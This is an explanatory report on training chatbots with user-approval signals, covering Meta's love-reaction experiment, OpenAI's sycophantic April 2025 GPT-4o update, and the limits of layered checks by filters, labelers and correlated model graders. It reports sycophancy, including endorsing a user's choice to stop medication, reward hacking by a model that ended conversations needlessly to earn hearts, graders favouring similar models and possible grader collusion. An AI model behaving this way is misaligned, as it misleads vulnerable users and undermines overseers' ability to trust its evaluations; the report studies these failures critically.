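Users also make new kinds of requests before developers can plan for them. Meta trained a reward model on annotators' judgements up to September 2024, and it correctly predicted their choices on a batch of October conversations only 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. After Meta added October's judgements to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72%. Developers who label only a fixed set of prompts wouldn't see how quickly those judgements go out of date.

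Some of the most serious failures are discovered only when vulnerable people use a model for their own problems. After ChatGPT's April 2025 update, users reported that it had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A labeler who plays such a user for a few minutes may not think of that request, and is not making a real decision about treatment.

Harm that develops slowly is harder to detect. Users rate a response within seconds, but the effects of advice about money, health or a relationship may take months to appear. OpenAI said that in its April 2025 update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's tests with real users lasted a week and measured engagement, which can rise even if the conversations are bad for the user.

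Kongsilp suggests that models could learn from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or canceling a booking. Politeness doesn't distort these actions, and they can reveal failures that the user couldn't see at first. But many kinds of advice lead to no action the developer can observe. To detect a gradual change in a user's wellbeing, the developer would have to link that person's conversations over months, which is difficult because privacy rules separate feedback from accounts.

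## Weighing user approval against other reward signals

How much harm biased ratings do depends on how much they count in training. Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer, so a developer with several reward signals has to combine them. The simplest way to combine two is a weighted average:

R = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user reward

R is the final score, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of user approval. The primary reward covers everything else the developer wants, such as accuracy and safety. Labelers or model graders usually judge these qualities.

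### How the weight decides which answer wins

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the user reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows their combined scores at different weights.

| Weight of user approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
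| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Once w passes one third, training makes flattery more likely, even though the scores from both reward models stay the same. In general, the flattering answer wins when w exceeds a / (a + b), where a is the candid answer's lead on the primary reward and b is the flattering answer's lead on the user reward. Here a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, so the threshold is one third.

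The weight at which the flattering answer outscores the candid one varies by prompt. If the primary reward had favored the candid answer by only 0.05, the flattering answer would have scored higher from a weight of about 8%. Raising w therefore increases the number of prompts on which flattery scores higher, and no weight above zero rules this out for every prompt.

A signal's weight alone also doesn't show how much influence it has, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If the user reward model spread its scores twice as widely, the flattering answer would lead by 1.2 on that model and win overall at weights of 20% and up.

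Adding a signal unrelated to flattery can also make the flattering answer score higher. With 70% of the weight on the primary reward and 30% on the user reward, the candid answer wins narrowly, because its weighted advantage on the primary reward (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) is larger than the flattering answer's on the user reward (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). If the developer then moves 20% of the weight from the primary reward to a formatting score, on which both answers do equally well, the candid answer's advantage falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The flattering answer then wins, even though the weight of user approval hasn't changed.

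### Meta's experiment with love reactions

Meta has tested different weights on real users of Meta AI, its general chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used "love reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

The team chose love reactions partly because they are easy to interpret and partly because people who give them tend to come back. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people wrote on their first day, but it can't show that pleasing answers made them return, because people who like chatbots may be more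 likely both to give love reactions and to come back.

Meta used three reward models. The first estimated the probability that an answer would receive a love reaction. Meta trained it on a million examples and raised the share with love reactions to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. Every answer without a reaction counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it. The second model learned helpfulness from expert annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and the third learned to penalize answers that annotators had labeled unsafe.

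The love model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely love a refusal. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the bias in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract it.

The formula above simplifies the training. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each task counted, not how three scores for the same answer added up. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. The team trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, that differed only in the weight for love reactions.

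| Version | Love weight | Share of total weight | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0% | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Meta measured the changes in love reactions in a live test that randomly assigned users to a version. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions per million answers rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase is 0.7% to 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, and some people give far more love reactions than others. The true uncertainty is probably larger, so the moderate version's gain may be due to chance, while the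 aggressive version's gain is much less likely to be.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up, which is hard to reconcile with their results. The version that gained 28% lost 16% on helpfulness, and safety scores fell for both versions. They consider the moderate version a healthy balance.

The extra love reactions came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers hardly changed in length, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user thanked the chatbot, for example, it wished them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". The increase in love reactions is therefore weak evidence that the answers had become more useful.

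People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version of the model also learned to exploit this habit by ending conversations needlessly. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

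Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but its lower weight reduced the distortion without removing it. Both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one sample answer, the moderate version told a user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting.

The love model was better at predicting users' reactions than at training a chatbot. Across ten earlier chat models, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions after release. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop a release that users would like less. None of those ten models had been trained directly on love reactions. Such training may teach a model to raise the score in ways that don't please people, as happened later with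 the failed update of Meta's AI characters.

For future work, the researchers propose counting the love score only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the earlier example, a minimum primary reward of 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer, however heavily the love score is weighted. This is safer than a weighted average because a high love score can't make up for poor content. But it works only if the helpfulness model gives flattering answers low scores, and labelers' preference for agreeable answers can make it less likely to do so.

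### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when a combination like this reaches hundreds of millions of people. The company published a short account of its GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

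User approval had already influenced the model before then. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach models its principles. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a second source of user feedback. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a summary of which kind of answer they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization".

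The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a harmless example in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

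OpenAI states parts of its account as fact, including the new reward signal, the results of its pre-launch tests, the lack of a launch test for sycophancy and the decision to release the model. It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

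This explanation is plausible, and the example with the formatting score shows how it could happen. But OpenAI published neither the weights nor the results of retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company that examined the update reached the firmer conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

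Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the April one was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The side-by-side comparisons may have made the March version flattering, but nobody has published a test of this.

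### The warning before launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, has employees talk to the model at length and checks its safety. It also lets a small number of users try the model in an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions.

The April model did well on most of these checks. Its results on the fixed tests generally looked good. In the A/B test, users liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return to it each day. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

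The correct warning came from employees who talked to the model. Like labelers, they supplied human judgement, but they were specialists who knew the Model Spec well and could explore the model's behavior over many conversations. OpenAI says some of them felt that the model was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the model had seemed too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but OpenAI's version makes the fault seem harder to foresee.

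OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to users' positive response than to the impressions of employees who tested it, and later called this "the wrong call". The good results, which may have made a few employees' unease look like a matter of taste, contained much less evidence about sycophancy than their number suggested. The fixed tests didn't cover sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had trained the model on the first two, so it would naturally do well on them. The employees' conversations with the model were the only check before launch that was likely to reveal the fault.

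In its brief on the incident, Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI had substantially cut its safety staff over the previous year. A larger team might have built a sycophancy test sooner, but the cuts alone don't explain the launch, because the remaining employees did notice that something was wrong.

The update began to reach users on Thursday, 24 April, and everyone had it the next day. Many complained publicly that ChatGPT now praised everything they wrote. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday, 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

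Users approved of the model in the A/B test and then exposed its fault within two days. The people who complained online were probably not typical users, but they could describe the problem in words and compare examples with one another.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability. It committed to blocking releases based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early test phase to give direct feedback, and to announce its updates in more detail.

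The power to block a release is the most direct response to what went wrong, because the company had a correct warning but no rule requiring it to act. But OpenAI hasn't explained who makes the decision or how strong the testers' doubts must be, and its commitment doesn't give the testers a veto. Competition could also make such a rule hard to apply. In December 2025, Schechner and colleagues reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. The report doesn't link their objections to sycophancy, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

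A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April model, but such a test only helps with faults that somebody has already identified. It is also hard to design, because a model can be kind without being dishonest. If the test can't distinguish kindness from sycophancy, a developer that relies on it may end up with a cold model instead of an honest one. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn test, is designed to measure sycophancy without penalizing empathy.

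According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI said it had also adjusted its training to limit the weight of user feedback in future models. It hasn't published the limit. Meta's results suggest that a low weight reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

In its first account, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that outcomes such as whether a user returns are much harder to predict, because they may have little to do with any particular answer. A user's return also isn't necessarily a sign of benefit, since the April model apparently did well on that measure too. OpenAI and MIT researchers had already followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot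 more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it does make frequent use a poor measure of satisfaction.

### How later models score

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

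Many users disliked the change. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers soon after the launch, and the same month it announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", as Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, attributes this partly to the company's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. Publicly, OpenAI cited the small number of people still using it.

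Published sycophancy scores are scarce and hard to compare. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), a second-hand check of developers' claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. These are relative reductions on Anthropic's own test, so they don't show how often the newer models are still sycophantic. The same assessment mentions substantial improvements in GPT-5 but gives no figure.

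OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, lists no sycophancy test in its contents. It does include a test of emotional reliance, in which a program plays a difficult user over a long conversation. 96.1% of answers from the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two results comparable. The test is weak evidence about sycophancy in general, because a model can agree with a false claim about tax law without making the user dependent on it.

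OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), says the model offers a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", again without giving a score. OpenAI may run the sycophancy tests it promised without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether ChatGPT flatters people less than it did in 2025.

### Whether to train on approval at all

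Some critics think developers should not train on thumbs-up ratings at any weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped create InstructGPT, responded to the company's account by calling such data risky to use because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the source of a reward matters more than its weight. A model that finds a shortcut to a reward for solving mathematics problems produces some worthless solutions, whereas the shortcut to a reward from users is to manipulate them. The experiments in which models learned to deceive simulated users support this concern, though nobody has shown the same effect in a commercial model.

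Reward models based on labelers' choices also reward what people like, so the objection applies to them too. It applies less strongly because labelers rarely judge answers to their own questions.

OpenAI holds that every reward signal has quirks and that this one is often useful, since a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". It therefore chose to limit the signal instead of dropping it. The company also has a commercial reason to keep it. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena. Visitors to that public website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, strongly preferred answers that endorsed bad moral claims. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that user signals had given ChatGPT's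 daily use a "'wow' bump".

According to the same report, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. This suggests that the user signals mainly made the model more appealing, as Meta's love reactions did. Some employees warned even then that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

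The documents on GPT-5.6 don't reveal whether thumbs ratings are still a reward signal or how much weight they have. OpenAI's data policy allows it to train on rated conversations, and the memo suggests that the company intended to keep using user signals, but more effectively.

OpenAI's defense concerns thumbs-down ratings, while Lowe's criticism concerns thumbs-up ratings, so a developer could accept both by using complaints and ignoring praise. Complaints have biases too, since users may mark down a justified refusal or an unwelcome truth. A developer can reduce this problem by letting users flag possible faults and having another person or a model decide whether they are real. OpenAI already does this when it tests for factual errors. It collects conversations that users flagged as containing mistakes, removes identifying details and has new models answer the same prompts. A model grader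 with web access then checks the facts, so answers don't score higher for being pleasant. On these prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's.

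## Whether one layer catches what another misses

OpenAI's test for factual errors combines users' reports with a model grader's checks, and each makes up for a weakness of the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey by a large group of experts, suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for AI in general. This is called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but a hazard gets through only where the gaps line up.

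*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that people recommend layers without working out how much each one adds. How much filters, labelers and users each add depends mostly on how often they miss the same problems.

### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful items. One layer misses 10% of them, another 20% and the last 50%, and an item gets through only if all three miss it.

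- If the misses are independent: 10% × 20% × 50% = 1%, or 10 items
- If the misses coincide as far as possible: 10%, or 100 items

When the layers' failures overlap completely, the two weaker layers miss everything that the best one misses, so they add nothing. The gap between independent and overlapping failures grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide.

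The share of items that gets past all three layers could be lower than 1%. The layers miss 800 items in total, and if these were all different items, nothing would get through. A developer could try to get closer to that result by choosing layers with opposite weaknesses.

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on layered safeguards, models misses that are only partly independent. It assumes that some share of harmful items gets past every layer for a common reason, and that the remaining misses are independent. If that share is 5% and each layer's overall miss rate stays the same, about 5.4% of harmful items get through all three layers, and adding more layers cannot bring the total below 5%. A fourth layer that misses half of harmful items would lower the total only to about 5.2%. If all misses were independent, 1% would get through three layers, and the fourth would halve that.

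These figures leave out false alarms, which accumulate when any layer can remove an item. Three layers that each independently flag 5% of harmless items by mistake would together remove about 14% of them. More flags also don't necessarily mean more harmful items caught, as the 2026 audit of filters and guardrails found.

### Layers that examine different things

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if all the layers examine the same items. In data curation they often don't, because filters process whole corpora, labelers read samples, and users see a model's answers after its release.

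Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful documents, and labelers then check 1% of the documents it passed. If they recognize 80% of the harmful ones they read, they catch only 0.8% of the harmful documents that got past the filter. The overall miss rate falls from 10% to 9.92%, not to the 2% that multiplying the two miss rates, 10% and 20%, would give. The labelers' work can still be valuable if they notice a pattern that helps the developer repair the filter.

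Users' miss rate shouldn't be multiplied by a filter's, because a filter's is a share of documents and users' is a share of answers, and nobody can say in general how many harmful answers result from one missed document. Users also report a harmful answer only after someone has received it, so their feedback can prevent a repetition but not the first case.

In some arrangements, several layers check the same item. When contractors read ChatGPT conversations that a privacy filter has already processed, they can notice a phone number the filter failed to mask. A cascade doesn't offer this protection, because items the first check misses never reach the second.

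### Why the same items get through

Different layers may miss the same item for the same reason. If labelers don't recognize a coded insult, they mark it as harmless, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to let it through. Model graders have often learned from much the same text as the models they grade, and sometimes one is a copy of the other. Users and labelers both tend to like agreeable answers, so adding users' ratings to labelers' rankings gives little protection against flattery. The April 2025 update suggests that it can make flattery worse.

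A shared written policy can have the same effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote programs to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites a recent test of twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

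Ambiguous texts are difficult for both people and language models to classify. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. When the three researchers disagreed about a text, the models and crowdworkers were also more divided about it. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

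Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to find texts that need a clearer rule. But agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is right. If a clear policy leaves out a kind of harm, every judge who follows it carefully will miss it.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human feedback and training on AI feedback could both fail under five of these conditions, such as when judging an answer is about as hard as writing it. AI feedback could also fail under a sixth, in which the grader colludes with the model it grades. They reached these results by argument rather than experiment and describe them as exploratory.

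### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

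Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

The 60% figure describes which mistake two models make when both are wrong, but the joint-miss calculation depends on how often both are wrong about the same item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

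Each model was wrong on between 28 and 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli expresses the panel's value as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

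Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer.

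Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli purposely chose many pairs that people disagreed about. But even on the 179 clearest pairs, the nine models were worth fewer than three independent votes. A panel of people would be worth four to six, by a rough estimate that treats the people as interchangeable.

Model graders also favor models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agreed on multiple-choice versions of the same questions than their accuracy would predict. The correlation between similarity and grade averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since better models resemble good graders, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65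 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that when a small model labeled data to train a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. But across 130 models from different developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, and if the trend has continued, a developer that uses one leading model to check another today gets a less independent check than these figures suggest.

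### Combining people with models

People's mistakes overlap less with a model's than two models' mistakes do with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent and about 35% if they had overlapped as much as possible. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Google's Gemini's was 0.60.

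Someone who always knew which judge to trust would have been right on 78% of items, but finding a practical rule for choosing was hard. In 260 set-ups, Shi and colleagues tried to choose between people's and models' judgments based on how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better judge alone. A developer filtering a corpus can avoid this choice by removing whatever either judge flags, though this produces more false alarms. That approach doesn't work for choosing which of two answers to reward, because the developer needs a single verdict.

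People were less useful as a separate layer when they saw the model's suggestions. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from the model with reasons for each. Their accuracy on all items hardly changed, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with fact-checking. Using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings gave better results than using either alone. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and explanation, but less so when they saw only the search results and evidence. The two studies suggest that a combination can work on a suitable task, but that a developer has to test it on that task. They also support giving labelers evidence to check rather than the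 AI's answer.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two checks of the same items can indicate how much both have missed. Suppose that one check finds 80 harmful items and another finds 50, and that 40 items appear on both lists. The second check found 40 of the first one's 80, so it seems to catch about half of all harmful items. Its 50 finds would then be half of the total:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

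Together the checks found 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different items, so about 10 remain.

The Danish biologist Petersen used this method in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord, and software engineers later used it to estimate how many defects remained after an inspection. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) applied it to deaths at work in Norway. The labor inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimated total of 246. The two registers contained 214 different deaths, so 32 seemed to be missing. Two other registers contained exactly 32 more. The match is partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and all four may have missed some deaths.

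The estimate is too low when both checks tend to miss the same kinds of items. Suppose that, in the first example, another 100 harmful items use coded language that neither check recognizes. The estimate is still 100 because these items appear on neither list. But the true total is 200, and the checks have missed 110 items instead of 10.

Shi and colleagues' results show how large this error is on real judgements, if a correct answer counts as a find. Out of every 100 items, people found 62.5, Sonnet found 65.3, and both found 49.8. The formula gives a total of about 82, which implies that people and Sonnet both missed 4 items, but they actually both missed 22.

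*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of medical records, describes a similar problem. The hospital doctors who enter a diagnosis in one database often also report the case to another. The review recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether two of them depend on each other. But a third source can't reveal a blind spot that all three share. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the method always requires an assumption that the data can't test. It also mentions an attempt to count labeling errors from the overlap between model judges, which gave ranges too wide to be very useful.

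False alarms cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one list is complete and half the entries on the other are harmless, a formula in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an estimate twice the true total. People therefore need to confirm the entries on both lists before the lists are compared.

With confirmed lists, a high estimate of the number of texts both checks missed is a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is weak reassurance. Reading a random sample of the texts that passed both checks works even if the checks aren't independent, but as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes, the sample has to be large when misses are rare.

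### Which layer catches which harm

The table shows what each layer tends to catch or miss, and whether measurement or only argument supports each entry.

| Harm | Automated filters | Labelers | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Catch listed words, miss new ones (argument) | Catch those they know (argument) | Catches some after release (argument) |
| Personal data | Catch most details of the listed kinds (measurement) | Catch leftovers in texts they read (argument) | Mostly misses (argument) |
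| Hazardous knowledge | Catch much of it (measurement) | Miss without specialist training (argument) | Misses, as people who want it don't complain (argument) |
| Subtle bias | Miss it (argument) and can add to it (measurement) | Often miss (measurement) | Misses, as users see only their own answers (argument) |
| Confident error | Mostly miss (argument) | Often miss (measurement) | Catches what users can check (measurement, simulated users) |
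| Flattery | Miss (argument) | Catch some, reward some (measurement) | Often rewards it (measurement) |
| Slow effects on users | Miss (argument) | Miss (argument) | Mostly misses (argument) |

Only eight of the 21 entries are even partly supported by measurement, and these tests used different data, so they don't give miss rates that can be multiplied to get a combined rate. Labelers are most likely to add something to filters when the problem is slurs or personal data, because the harm is visible in the text and they can often tell when a filter has misread the context. Labelers and users tend to misjudge confident errors and flattery in the same direction, so a different kind of check, such as a grader that looks up the facts, should help more than additional ratings.

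Labelers judging subtle bias may get more help from a model than from other people. On the 120 questions about bias and fairness in Shi and colleagues' tests, the model was often right where people were wrong, and its suggestions raised people's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. On the deception tests, people corrected a relatively large share of the model's mistakes.

When one of the three layers misses hazardous knowledge, the other two provide little backup, but other safeguards can provide some. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data made it more resistant to attacks that directly manipulate its internal activity. Filtering and circuit breaking work in different ways, so they share fewer weaknesses than two filters would.

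The rows cover only harms that somebody has thought to list. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that existing lists of harms probably over-represent developers' views. Such lists also tend to overlook the circumstances of particular communities, and discussions of safety concentrate on users rather than other people a system affects. For example, if a chatbot repeats a false accusation, the accused person may never see the answer and so can't give it a thumbs-down.
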